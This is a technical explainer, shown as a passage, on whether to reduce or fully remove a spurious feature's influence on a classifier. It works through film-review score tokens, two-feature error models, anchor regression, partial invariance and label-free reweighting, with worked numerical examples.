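# Reducing a spurious feature's effect on a classifier compared with removing it entirely

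## What it means to remove a feature's effect and what it means to reduce it

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. Developers train it on labeled examples, and it learns patterns that help predict the labels, including misleading ones. A *spurious feature* is a feature whose link with the label in the training data is stronger than, or different from, the link the classifier should rely on. A developer who finds one can try to remove its influence on the output completely or reduce that influence to the size it ought to have. Developers usually choose complete removal. The argument for reduction is that a feature whose link with the label is too strong in the training data can still carry some information, which complete removal discards.

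Film reviews on the website IMDB often include a score out of ten in the text. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, compare two such reviews. One is negative overall but contains a high score, so a classifier that relies on the score will get it wrong. The other is ambiguously worded, and its "8/10" is a useful clue to the reviewer's opinion. Removing the scores from all reviews makes the first easier to classify but takes away the clearest piece of evidence in the second. A text classifier reads its input as tokens, which are words or short strings that it treats as units. For simplicity, "8/10" can count as one token that is either present or absent.

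Classifiers do use these scores. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, built a tool that searches for a small edit that reverses a classifier's decision. Their film-review classifier was right on 95.9% of test reviews, but changing "7/10" to "4/10" in one glowing review was enough to make its prediction negative. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, took 100 test reviews that contain a score. Deleting the score changed the prediction for 9% of them. Replacing it with ten minus the score changed 34%, and giving every positive review a 1 and every negative review a 10 changed 38%.

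These tests show that the score affects the classifier, but not whether the effect is too large. A human reader would also hesitate over an otherwise positive review that ends in 1/10. Pezeshkpour and colleagues count the score as an artifact because they take the task to be inferring sentiment from free text that does not state the answer. Someone who only wants the reviews classified correctly need not accept that restriction.

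### Learned effect and true effect

T is 1 if the token is present and 0 if it is absent, and X is the rest of the text. The classifier's output, f(X, T), is its probability that the review is positive, and g(X, T) is the correct probability.

- The *learned effect* is the average of f(X, 1) − f(X, 0) over all texts: how far the output moves when the token appears and all else stays the same.
- The *true effect* is the average of g(X, 1) − g(X, 0): how far the correct label moves under the same change.

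*Ordinary training* fits the classifier to the training labels with no correction. *Complete removal* is any method whose target is a learned effect of zero. *Partial control* is any method whose target is between zero and the effect ordinary training would produce, and the natural target is the true effect. Bansal and Sharma let the developer set the target, which can be zero.

A correlation in the data does not measure either quantity. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. They had a language model edit suspicious patterns out of the sentences while keeping the meaning, then measured the learned effect directly by recording how far the classifier's probabilities moved. One pattern ("always" or "every" in the first sentence, "never" or "no" in the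 second) had an odds ratio of 10 with its label in the training data, but neither of the two classifiers they tested relied on it.

For the true effect the main obstacle is a *confounder*, something that influences both the feature and the label and so makes them go together. In the film reviews it is the writer's intent. Someone who sets out to praise a film chooses warm adjectives and tends to add a high score as well. Take 200 invented reviews:

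| Wording | Token | Reviews | Chance of a positive label | Expected positive labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | present | 80 | 0.95 | 76 |
| Positive | absent | 20 | 0.85 | 17 |
| Negative | present | 10 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Negative | absent | 90 | 0.15 | 13.5 |

Of the 90 reviews with the token, 78.5 are positive on average, a share of 0.872. Of the 110 without it, 30.5 are positive, a share of 0.277. The raw difference is about 0.59. With wording held fixed, the token raises the positive share by 0.10 in both halves of the table, so its true effect is 0.10. The other 0.49 or so arises because 89% of the reviews with the token have positive wording, compared with 18% of those without.

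Here, complete removal aims to reduce the token's effect to 0, and partial control aims for 0.10. It is harder to say what effect ordinary training would produce. A classifier with unlimited data that understood the wording perfectly would also give the token an effect of 0.10, while one that could read only the token would give it 0.59. Real classifiers can give it an effect well above the true one, because only 30 of the 200 reviews (those with positive wording and no token, or negative wording and the token) help separate the token's influence from that of the wording. Bansal and Sharma describe this as underspecification, meaning that several classifiers fit the data about equally well but weigh the features differently, and ordinary training may return any of them.

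In these 200 reviews the token never changes the best guess, since 0.95 and 0.85 are both above one half and 0.25 and 0.15 are both below. It would change the guess for a review with ambiguous wording, such as the second of the two film reviews above, where the chances might be 0.55 with the token and 0.45 without. Keeping the right amount of effect helps mostly in such borderline cases, so a test set with few of them will show little benefit.

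A feature and a label can become linked through selection as well as confounding, as Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues describe in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021). Suppose a training set includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do. Genre and score will then be correlated in the sample, even if the two are unrelated among films in general. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) builds both mechanisms into test data, along with a third in which the label generates the token.

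### Two reasons for keeping some of the effect

The 0.10 in the example could mean that the token changes the correct label, or that the token is evidence about the label without changing it.

"Not" is a token of the first kind. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe such features with two quantities from the study of causation. For the *probability of necessity*, take an example that has the feature and the label y, and ask how likely it is that the label would stop being y if one swapped the feature for something else that fits the context. For the *probability of sufficiency*, take an example that lacks the feature and has some other label, and ask how likely it is that putting the feature in would produce y. If Y(x) is the label the example would have with the feature X set to x, and Y(not x) the label with X set to something else,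 then in a given context

- probability of necessity = P( Y(not x) ≠ y, given X = x and Y = y )
- probability of sufficiency = P( Y(x) = y, given X ≠ x and Y ≠ y )

Averaging over contexts gives one necessity score and one sufficiency score for each pair of feature and label. Joshi and colleagues call a feature spurious to the extent that its sufficiency falls short of 1, and they divide spurious features into two types. *Irrelevant* features score low on both measures. In their example, blanking out the director's name "Spielberg" in a sentence that calls his new film brilliant leaves the sentence just as positive. *Necessary* features have high necessity and low sufficiency. For example, "The differential will not grow" contradicts an earlier sentence saying that the differential compounds to a large sum over time. If "not" is blanked out, nobody can determine the label, but "not" creates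 a contradiction only in combination with the other words. A classifier's output should not depend on the director's name, but even an ideal reader has to use "not". Joshi and colleagues found that erasing a necessary feature from a model's internals reduced accuracy far more than erasing an irrelevant one.

They admit that almost every feature in language would, strictly speaking, count as spurious under their definition, because context can change the effect of almost any word.

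"Not" also shows a weakness in measuring effects by an average. Adding it to "the food was good" lowers the sentiment, while adding it to "the food was bad" raises it. If both kinds of sentence are equally common, the average effect is zero, although every label has flipped. *Invariance* is the stricter property that changing the feature does not change the output for any input. Veitch and colleagues write it as f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values z and z′, where X(z) is the text as it would have been with the feature set to z. A classifier can have a learned effect of zero without being invariant. The average is a fair summary for a score whose effect is nearly always in one direction, but it is close to useless for negation.

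Correlations also don't show which features change the label. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy grammar that produces sentences like "the pizza was amazing". If three quarters of the sentences about pizza are positive, then "pizza" predicts the label, even though replacing it with "sushi" wouldn't change the sentiment. A feature can also change the label without predicting it. If half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones have negated verbs, then neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the label by itself, but flipping either one flips the sentiment. Eisenstein concludes that nobody can meaningfully call a feature spurious without knowledge of the subject matter.

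The film score fits the second reason better. If the label records what the reviewer thought of the film, the opinion came first and produced both the wording and the "8/10". Editing the score in a finished review would not change that opinion, so the token's effect on the label is zero in the strict sense. Among reviewers who chose similar words, those who also wrote the score liked the film more often, and the 0.10 measures that difference. Bansal and Sharma instead assume that an annotator reads the whole text and decides on a label. The score can then sway the annotator, so 0.10 is an effect in the strict sense.

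Veitch and colleagues make the same distinction between text that causes the label (readers vote on whether a product review is helpful) and a label that causes the text (a star rating behind a film review). Eisenstein notes that many tasks fit both descriptions, and film reviews seem to be one of them. For pure prediction, 0.10 is the right target either way, as long as reviewers behave the same in use as in training. The reason for the effect matters under *distribution shift*, when the data met in use differ from the training data. Reviewers' scoring habits can change from one website to the next while the meaning of "not" stays the same, so an effect that rests on evidence alone is more fragile.

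A spurious feature can still be useful for prediction. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Both follow the phase of the moon. Lighting up the sky wouldn't move the tide, but the correlation is stable, and a model that predicted tides from night-time brightness might do fairly well. Similarly, a director's name is informative if that director's films usually earn praise. Joshi and colleagues still want the classifier to ignore the name, and that preference has to rest on a doubt that the link will last or on a view of what the task is.

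Researchers do not agree on which of these objections defines the problem. Bell and Wang coded 287 machine-learning papers, many of them under more than one heading. They found that 44% described spurious correlations as failing to carry over to new data, 36% described them as irrelevant to the task, and only 4% used a causal definition. The definition affects which remedy is appropriate. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label, which implies that its effect should always be removed entirely. There is a case for partial control only with features like the film score, which predict the label less well than the training data suggest but better than chance.

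### Ways of aiming at zero

Most existing methods aim at complete removal, by one of four main routes.

- **Deletion.** The developer strips the token from every text, so that the classifier never sees it.
- **Balancing.** The developer drops or reweights training examples until the token and the label no longer go together.
- **Erasure.** The developer takes the classifier's *representation*, the list of numbers that encodes an input before the final decision, and removes the part that reveals whether the token was there.
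- **Penalty.** The developer adds a term to the training objective that grows when the output varies with the feature.

These methods do not all produce the same classifier. In the worked example, deleting the token leaves a classifier that uses only the wording and gives a positive label a probability of 0.93 for positive wording and 0.16 for negative wording. Balancing reweights the 200 reviews so that positive and negative labels are equally common both with the token and without it, then refits the classifier. The token now *lowers* the probability of a positive label, by about 0.20 for positive wording and 0.27 for negative wording. This happens because the new weights count negative reviews with the token much more heavily, and about a third of those have positive wording, compared with 4% of the negative reviews without it. Positive wording is therefore weaker evidence of a positive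 label when the token is present. Removing a feature's correlation with the label in the training data does not necessarily remove its learned effect, at least when the feature is correlated with other evidence.

Veitch and colleagues show that the appropriate penalty depends on the direction of causation between text and label. When the label causes the text, the classifier's outputs should have the same distribution with and without the feature among examples that share a label. When the text causes the label and a confounder links the feature to the label, the distributions should match across all examples. The wrong penalty may fail to make the classifier invariant to the feature, or may discard more information than necessary. Bansal and Sharma describe a penalty that grows with the squared gap between the learned effect and a target the developer sets, so it can be used to remove the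 effect or to reduce it.

### Groups and measures of accuracy

The reviews fall into four groups according to their label and whether they contain the token. The *majority groups*, which follow the usual pattern, are positive reviews with the token and negative reviews without it. They contain 158 of the 200 reviews on average. The *minority groups* are positive reviews without the token (30.5 on average) and negative reviews with it (11.5). Minority groups often make up a much smaller share of the data. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water, and only 56 of their 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. After ordinary training, their classifier was right on 97.3% of test images overall but on only 60.0% in its worst group.

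*Total accuracy* is the share of all test examples that the classifier gets right, so it depends on how common each group is. *Average group accuracy* is the mean of the groups' accuracies, with each group counted equally. In the worked example, a classifier that used only the token would have a total accuracy of 79% and an average group accuracy of 50%, because it would get every majority review right and every minority review wrong. Many papers also report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy on any group. In these papers, "average accuracy" usually means total accuracy.

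The measures can rank methods differently because a smaller learned effect tends to help the minority groups and hurt the majority groups. When Ravuru and Srivastava corrected a toxic-comment classifier for features it had relied on, accuracy in the worst of 16 groups rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while total accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. In a hypothetical comparison, one method is right on 99% of each majority group and 20% of each minority group, and a second is right on 85% and 70%. The second has higher average group accuracy, 77.5% to 59.5%. If nine in ten test examples belong to the majority groups, the first has higher total accuracy, 91.1% to 83.5%, and this remains true as long as the majority share is above about 78%.

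## Theory: when the best predictor keeps part of an unreliable feature

With unlimited data, a classifier that understood the wording perfectly would learn the right effect for the token in the 200 invented reviews without correction. This no longer holds if the link between feature and label changes between training and use. Reviewers on another website may give high scores more freely, which makes an "8/10" weaker evidence of a good opinion. How much of the feature the best predictor keeps then depends on how much the link can change. A two-feature model is enough to work this out.

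### A model with one stable and one unreliable feature

Let Y be the quantity to predict, with mean 0 and variance 1. The predictor sees two features:

- X = Y + noise, which is stable
- S = aY + noise, which is unreliable

Both noise terms have mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent of Y and of each other. For film reviews, Y could be the reviewer's opinion, X the warmth of the wording, and S the score in the text. The number a measures how closely the score follows the opinion. It equals 1 in the training data and may be lower when the classifier is used.

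The predictor is wX + vS, so v is the learned effect of S. Its error is

Y − wX − vS = (1 − w − va)Y − w(noise in X) − v(noise in S)

The three parts are uncorrelated and each random term has variance 1, so the expected squared error is

(1 − w − va)² + w² + v²

Ordinary training chooses w and v to minimize this error at a = 1. Setting the derivatives to zero gives w = 1 − w − v and v = 1 − w − v, so both weights are 1/3 and the error is 3 × (1/3)² = 0.333. Complete removal sets v to 0, which makes the error (1 − w)² + w². The minimum is 0.500 at w = 1/2, for any value of a.

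Now suppose that a can lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1. At a = 0.5, the predictor from ordinary training has an error of (1 − 1/3 − 1/6)² + 2/9 = 0.472. This is still lower than the error from removal, but a predictor fitted for a = 0.5 does even better. Setting the derivatives to zero gives w = 1 − w − v/2 and v = w/2, so w = 4/9 and v = 2/9, and the error at a = 0.5 is (4/9)² + (4/9)² + (2/9)² = 0.444. This predictor's error falls to 0.358 as a rises to 1, so its worst-case error is 0.444. No other predictor has a lower worst-case error, because 0.444 is the lowest error possible at a = 0.5.

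The table gives the errors at four values of a. The percentages are accuracies in a version of the model where the label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the noises are normally distributed, and the classifier predicts the sign of wX + vS.

| Predictor | w | v | a = 1 | a = 0.5 | a = 0 | a = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full use | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 (92.1%) | 0.472 (85.6%) | 0.667 (76.0%) | 1.222 (50.0%) |
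| Partial use | 0.444 | 0.222 | 0.358 (91.0%) | 0.444 (86.8%) | 0.556 (81.4%) | 0.852 (67.3%) |
| Complete removal | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 (84.1%) | 0.500 (84.1%) | 0.500 (84.1%) | 0.500 (84.1%) |

If a can be 0, removing the feature gives the lowest worst-case error. At a = 0 the error is (1 − w)² + w² + v², which is at least 0.500 when v = 0 and always above 0.500 when v is nonzero. The same holds if a can also be negative, because the range still includes 0. If the lowest possible value of a is L, between 0 and 1, the best v is L/(2 + L²) and the worst-case error is 1/(2 + L²). That error is 0.356 for L = 0.9 but 0.498 for L = 0.1, so keeping part of the feature can have almost no advantage over removal even when the link is always positive.

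A developer who can only guess at *a* might look at the break-even points instead. The partial predictor in the table beats removal when *a* is above 0.24, full use beats removal when *a* is above 0.42, and full use beats the partial predictor only when *a* is above 0.73.

The analysis so far assumes that the developer cares about the worst case. Suppose instead that the developer cares about the average error across websites, and that a is 1 on nine websites out of ten and −1 on the tenth. Full use of the feature gives an average error of 0.422, and removal gives 0.500. The best choice, w = 0.405 and v = 0.238, gives an average error of 0.405, although its error on the tenth website is 0.915. In this model, removal minimizes the average error only if a averages zero across websites. Two people who agree on every fact about the feature can therefore still disagree about removing it if only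 one of them has to avoid failure on every website.

### Protection against shifts up to a stated size

Statisticians have proved more general results of this kind for linear models. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, considers all changes in the data that neither act on Y directly nor alter how the features produce Y. If such changes can be arbitrarily strong, the causal coefficients give the lowest worst-case error, because with any other coefficients the error grows without limit as the changes get stronger.

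Changes in practice usually have some limit. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, propose a method for that case. It needs an *anchor*, a variable A that influences the data from outside, such as the location, the period or the laboratory batch. The method chooses the coefficients b that minimize

E[((Id − P_A)(Y − Xᵀb))²] + γ · E[(P_A(Y − Xᵀb))²]

Here Y − Xᵀb is the prediction error. P_A extracts the part of it that a linear function of the anchor can predict, and Id − P_A leaves the rest. If the anchor records which website a review came from, the extracted part is the average error on each website. The number γ sets how heavily that part counts:

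- At γ = 1 the two parts add up to the ordinary squared error, and the method is ordinary least squares.
- As γ grows, the method puts more weight on making the average error the same on every website.
- In the limit it becomes two-stage least squares, a standard way to estimate causal effects, which recovers the causal coefficients if the anchor influences Y only through X.

Their main theorem is that the quantity above equals the worst-case squared error over a set of shifts whose permitted size grows with γ. Choosing γ therefore means choosing how large a shift to guard against.

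One of their examples has a single feature, X. A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and H is a hidden confounder. The data follow X = A + H + noise and Y = X + 2H + noise, where H and both noises have variance 1. The true effect of X on Y is 1, but least squares gives 1.67 because H raises both X and Y. Applying the formula to this example gives a coefficient of 1 + 2/(2 + γ). When the predictor is used, an outside force replaces A with a fixed shift t, so X = t + H + noise. The expected squared error of a coefficient b is then 5 − 4(b − 1) + (b − 1)²(2 + t²). The table gives results for four shift sizes.

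| Setting | Coefficient | t = 0 | t = 1.8 | t = 2.24 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 8.00 | 19.00 |
| γ = 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 5.44 | 10.33 |
| γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 4.43 | 5.33 |
| γ → ∞ (true effect) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The setting γ = 5 has the lowest worst-case error for shifts up to √5 (about 2.24), and it remains better than the true effect until the shift passes 3.46. So the best coefficient for a limited shift is above the true effect, and here it keeps 0.29 of the 0.67 that confounding added. The true effect is the natural target if a developer can't say how large the shift will be, but a developer who can put a limit on the shift should use a somewhat larger coefficient.

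The guarantee rests on strong assumptions. The variables must follow a linear system whose coefficients stay the same in training and in use, with noise that is independent of the anchor. A shift may only add to the variables, in directions in which the anchor already moved them during training. The theorem does not apply to the two-feature model, because the number a that changes there is itself a coefficient, but both lead to an intermediate answer for the same reason. A developer of a text classifier would also need to know where the training texts came from and have to hope that the classifier behaves roughly like a linear model.

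The true effect is not always the safe choice. Rothenhäusler and colleagues also test a shift in the hidden variable H instead of X. In that test, the true effect of X does worse than both least squares and γ = 5 at every shift size they plot. Bühlmann's result does not cover this case because H acts directly on Y.

### When invariance discards useful information

A classifier is invariant to a feature if its output never changes with that feature. Veitch and colleagues show that the invariant classifier with the lowest training error does not, in general, have the lowest worst-case error when the relationship between the feature and the label in use is unknown (Theorem 4.4). The worst case is taken over all data distributions that share the training data's causal structure and label frequencies and differ only in the confounding or selection that links the feature to the label.

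The theory divides a text into three parts: one that does not depend on the feature, one that depends on the feature but does not influence the label, and one that depends on the feature and does influence the label. For example, a classifier might predict whether readers will vote a product review helpful, with the reviewer's sentiment as the feature. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, and readers find detail helpful on any website. A classifier that is invariant to sentiment has to ignore the detail that enthusiasm produced, so it loses information that would have been valid everywhere.

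Veitch and colleagues call the association *purely spurious* if, given the feature and the part of the text that does not depend on it, the rest of the text adds no information about the label. By the same theorem, if the association is purely spurious and no value of the feature determines the label, the best invariant classifier has the lowest worst-case error under the conditions of a companion theorem, the simplest of which is that the label causes the text. One of their test sets comes close to this case. They replaced "the" and "a" in clothing reviews with altered spellings such as "thexxxxx", so that the spelling correlated with the star rating. The spelling has no bearing on what the reviewer thought, so a classifier loses nothing by ignoring it if the correlation may disappear or reverse.

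Veitch and colleagues' experiments with natural reviews show the same trade-off as the two-feature model. They set the strength of the link between sentiment and label at 0.3 in training, on a scale where 0.5 means no link, and then varied it in the test data. Ordinary classifiers lost accuracy as the link moved away from 0.3, and at 0.8 the one predicting helpfulness did worse than chance. Classifiers with the penalty suited to the causal structure lost less accuracy as the link changed, but were somewhat less accurate at 0.3. Veitch and colleagues say their method discards more information than it needs to when the feature and the unaffected part of the text share a common cause. This is probably true of film reviews, since a reviewer's intent influences both the wording and the score.

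Requiring invariance can also be too strict when a feature's link to the label differs between groups of datasets but is steady within each group. *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues, 2023) starts from invariant risk minimization, a method that looks for features on which the same final predictor is best in every training environment (a dataset from one source or period). In the paper's example, the label is y = x₁ + c·x₂ + noise, where c is +1 in some environments and −1 in others, and a third feature, x₃, is y plus further noise. The only invariant predictor uses x₁ and ignores x₂ and x₃. If x₁, x₂ and the noise in y all have variance σ², its squared error is 2σ². A developer who knows the value of c in the new environment can train on the environments that share it and use x₂ as well, which halves the error to σ². Shrinking the weight on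 x₂ would not help if both signs were equally common, because the average link would be zero.

Their remedy, *partial invariance*, requires invariance only across environments that resemble the one the developer cares about. It relaxes the test a feature must pass to be kept, rather than aiming at an intermediate learned effect for each feature. They prove that partial invariance recovers a nearly invariant feature with high probability if the other features vary more and the developer can tell which environments are similar. Suppose there are n features, each chosen environment differs from the reference in at most δ of its feature weights, and the other features' weights have more than α times as many possible values. The probability is then at least (p/(p + 1))^m, where m is the number of chosen environments and p = (n − 1 − δ)α/δ. With 20 features, δ = 2, α = 3 and five chosen environments,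 p is 25.5 and the probability is at least 0.82. The proof also assumes that in one of the training environments only the features to be kept matter.

Choraria and colleagues tested the idea on house prices, training on houses built between 1910 and 1970 and testing on four later decades. With prices scaled to a variance of 1, full invariance gave an average squared error of 0.522, against 0.475 for ordinary training. Partial invariance, using only houses built from 1930 on, reduced the error to 0.427, but ordinary training on those same houses reached 0.431, so most of the gain in the average came from dropping old data. The gain in the worst decade was clearer, at 0.873 against 0.963. They also concede that in the simplified setting of their theorem, where the model sees only causes of the label, ordinary training would probably beat both kinds of invariance. Invariance becomes useful when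 the data also contain features like x₃, which are caused by the label or share a confounder with it.

### When the feature carries no information in use

A short proof supports complete removal. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) examines how to predict which search algorithm will do best on an optimization problem. Some algorithms only compare solutions, so they respond to the order of the solutions' values, not their size. The predictor's input measurements do depend on size, and in the training problems size helps predict which algorithm will do best.

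They split the input into a core part and a spurious part. Once one knows the core part, the spurious part still carries information about the target y in training but carries none in use. Let h be the trained predictor and h̄ the same predictor averaged over the spurious part, with the core part held fixed. Then in use

E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²]

The cross term is zero because the spurious part is unrelated to y once the core part is known. The last term is the variation that the spurious part causes in the output. It is positive whenever the predictor relies on that part, so any reliance raises the error.

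The two-feature model at a = 0 is an example. Its error is (1 − w)² + w² + v², and the last term in the proof is v². With full use of S, this term is 0.111, so switching off S in the trained predictor lowers the error from 0.667 to 0.556. Reaching 0.500 also requires refitting the weight on X, which ordinary training had set too low because the predictor was also using S.

The proof is correct, but it requires the strict condition that the feature adds no new information when the predictor is in use. Tanaka and colleagues point out that their own measurements do not meet this condition as a whole, since some of the information in them remains valid. The argument applies only to the part that loses its relation to the target. Few real features are likely to meet the condition completely. For example, a film score would have to become unrelated to the reviewer's opinion among reviews with the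 same wording.

In their experiments, they stretched and squeezed the values in the test problems without changing the order of the solutions, which leaves the right answer the same for algorithms that only compare solutions. A model with all 59 measurements explained 85% of the variance in the target on the original problems and 23% on the altered ones. A model with only the 36 measurements that the change cannot affect explained 45% on both, so removing the other 23 worked better on the altered problems than keeping them as they were. But when they computed the measurements from ranks instead of values, which discards size and keeps order, the model explained 66% on both. Dropping the 23 affected measurements had removed useful information about order along with the misleading information about size.

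Training can also separate the two. When Tanaka and colleagues gave the model both the value-based and the rank-based measurements and added altered copies of the training problems, it explained 69% of the variance across four new kinds of alteration, up from 26% without the copies. On the original problems, however, the variance explained fell from 85% to 76%. These figures come from 24 benchmark functions. When they allowed for the choice of functions, the comparison between all 59 measurements and the 36 unaffected ones became inconclusive, but the advantage of ranks remained.

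If the feature keeps some of its information, the damage depends on both the change in the data and the predictor's response to it. Bai, Currie and colleagues, in the 2026 version of *GRIT*, prove a bound that separates these. They assume that a model's internal features divide into stable directions, which relate to the label in the same way everywhere, and unstable directions, which may not. For a linear classifier with weights w, and with the logistic loss as the measure of error,

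error in use ≤ training error + change due to the stable features + ρ · ‖P_U w‖

The middle term accounts for changes in how common the stable features are. In the last term, ρ is the size of the shift in the unstable directions and ‖P_U w‖ is the total weight the classifier puts on them. A developer usually can't control ρ but can reduce the weight. The two-feature model contains the same kind of product, since the coefficient of Y in the prediction error rises by v(1 − a) when the link falls from 1 to a. At a = 1, that coefficient is 0.333 for both full and partial use. At a = 0.5, it is 0.500 for full use and 0.444 for partial use, because partial use has the smaller v.

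Bai and colleagues also analyze a penalty of adjustable strength. They use pairs of inputs that should differ only in the unstable features, such as the same bird on two backgrounds, and penalize the classifier by λ times the average squared difference between its scores for the two. In practice such pairs also differ a little in other respects, which they call noise. Two terms in their bound then pull in opposite directions:

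λσ²‖w*‖²/2 + ρ²/(8λ(g + σ²))

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, w* is the best set of weights on the stable features alone, and g measures how much the pairs vary in the unstable direction they cover least. A stronger penalty shrinks the second term, which comes from the remaining reliance on unstable features, but increases the first, because noisy pairs cause the penalty to suppress stable features too. Minimizing the sum gives λ = ρ/(2σ‖w*‖√(g + σ²)), so the penalty should be stronger when the developer expects a larger shift and weaker when the pairs are noisier.

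The intermediate penalty helps here because it protects stable information that an imprecise method would otherwise damage, which is a different reason for partial control from the one in the two-feature model. The bound compares the classifier with the best one that uses stable features alone, so it can't measure any benefit from keeping part of an unstable feature. With perfect pairs, σ would be zero and λ could grow without limit. A more precise method can therefore remove more, and Bai and colleagues found that projecting out the estimated unstable directions beat the penalty in 15 of 16 comparisons.

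One test used colored digits, with color as the spurious feature. Ordinary training reached 17.0% accuracy, the penalty 57.2% and projection 67.9%. With two labels, 17% is well below chance, which means the link between color and label had reversed. In that case, removal is also the better choice in the two-feature model.

### Adjusting the use of the feature to new data

The analysis so far assumes that the developer chooses v before seeing the new data. A predictor that could learn the new value of a would do better than any fixed choice. At a = −1, it would use w = 1/3 and v = −1/3 and have an error of 0.333, compared with 0.500 for removal. A feature whose link has reversed is as informative as before if the developer knows about the reversal.

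With enough labeled examples from the new source, a developer could simply refit the weights. Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, show how to do it without labels. Their method, Stable Feature Boosting, first trains a classifier on stable features only. On the new data it then works as follows:

1. The stable classifier gives each unlabeled example a probability of being positive. These probabilities supply provisional labels, Ŷ, which are often wrong.
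2. A second classifier learns to predict the provisional labels from the unstable feature S.
3. A correction turns its output into a prediction of the true label: P(Y = 1 | S) = (P(Ŷ = 1 | S) + ε₀ − 1)/(ε₀ + ε₁ − 1). Here ε₀ and ε₁ are the shares of truly negative and truly positive examples that got the right provisional label.
4. The method combines the two predictions by adding their log-odds and subtracting the log-odds of a positive label overall.

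The developer can estimate ε₀ and ε₁ without any true labels if the stable classifier is *calibrated*, meaning that of the examples it rates 75% likely to be positive, about 75% are positive.

Suppose a stable classifier is right 75% of the time and gives probabilities of 0.75 or 0.25, with positive and negative labels equally common. Provisional labels drawn from these probabilities are right with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. If only 10% of the examples with S present in the new data are positive, the second classifier is trained on provisional labels that are positive for 40% of them, and the correction recovers (0.40 + 0.625 − 1)/0.25 = 0.10. When the stable classifier gives such an example a probability of 0.75, combining its odds of 3 to 1 with the unstable feature's odds of 1 to 9 gives odds of 1 to 3, or a probability of 0.25. The unstable feature therefore changes the prediction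 from positive to negative, even though the stable classifier supplied the provisional labels used to learn that feature's effect.

Eastwood and colleagues ran a simulation with almost these numbers, in which the unstable feature agreed with the label 10% of the time in the new data. Ordinary training classified 9.9% of the new examples correctly, an invariant method 74.9%, and their method 89.2%, close to the maximum of 90%. On a set of colored digits, their method reached 88.1%, compared with 70.6% for its own stable classifier. The gains were smaller on less artificial data. In a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the adjustment added between two and three points in each style. On medical images of tissue, all the methods they tried performed about equally well after proper tuning.

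The method requires the stable classifier to be truly stable, calibrated, and better than chance on the new data. If the classifier is weak, the provisional labels are so noisy that the method needs many more unlabeled examples. Eastwood and colleagues consider finding a stable and calibrated classifier perhaps the greatest practical obstacle.

They also require the stable and unstable features to be independent of each other among examples with the same label. Without some such condition, unlabeled data cannot determine how to use the unstable feature. Suppose the stable feature X and the unstable feature S are independent coin flips, each 0 or 1. A label that is positive only when both are 1 has the same relation to X as a label that is positive only when X is 1 and S is 0. The unlabeled data are identical in the two cases, yet S = 1 should count toward a positive label in the first and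 against it in the second. In one simulation, their method still reached 88.6% although the condition did not hold. They suggest that the violation was weak in the test data or that a milder condition is enough.

The film reviews violate it badly. Among the positive reviews in the invented data, about 82% of those with positive wording contain the token, compared with 16% of those with negative wording. With wording as the stable feature, the correction gives a probability of 1.05 for a positive label given the token. The algorithm caps this at 1 and so labels every review containing the token positive, even though only a quarter of those with negative wording are.

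## Theory and tests of small training sets: why deleting a redundant feature can cost accuracy

In the two-feature model, removing S reduced accuracy because S carried information about the label that X lacked. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that when the training set is small, deleting a feature can raise the error even if it adds no information about the label to the other inputs.

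A Stanford AI Lab blog post about the study distinguishes this from two better-known causes of lost accuracy. The other features may be too noisy to determine the label, which calls for better measurements, or removing the spurious feature may damage the others, which calls for a more precise removal method. Khani and Liang rule out both by assumption, leaving a shortage of varied training data as the only cause.

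The theory assumes that d *core features*, z, determine the label exactly, as y = θ*ᵀz, and that the spurious feature is s = β*ᵀz. Because s can be computed from z, it is redundant. The *full model* uses z and s, and the *core model* uses z alone. With fewer than d training examples, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Both models use the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training procedure, reaches the same fit in linear regression if all the weights start at zero.

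### A case with one training example

Suppose y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z = [1, 0], so s = 1 and y = 2.

1. The core model needs a weight of 2 on z₁ to fit the example. The example contains no information about z₂, so the smallest fit gives it a weight of 0. The learned weights are [2, 0], and their squares add up to 4.
2. The full model needs weights on z₁ and s that add up to 2. It splits them equally, 1 and 1, because the squares then add up to only 2.
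3. The full model therefore predicts z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂. It behaves like a model with weights [2, α].

The true weights are [2, 2]. On a new example, the core model is off by 2z₂ and the full model by (2 − α)z₂, so deleting s raises the error when α is between 0 and 4. The training data don't show how z₂ affects the label. Using s amounts to assuming that z₂ affects the label as it affects s, while deleting s amounts to assuming that z₂ has no effect.

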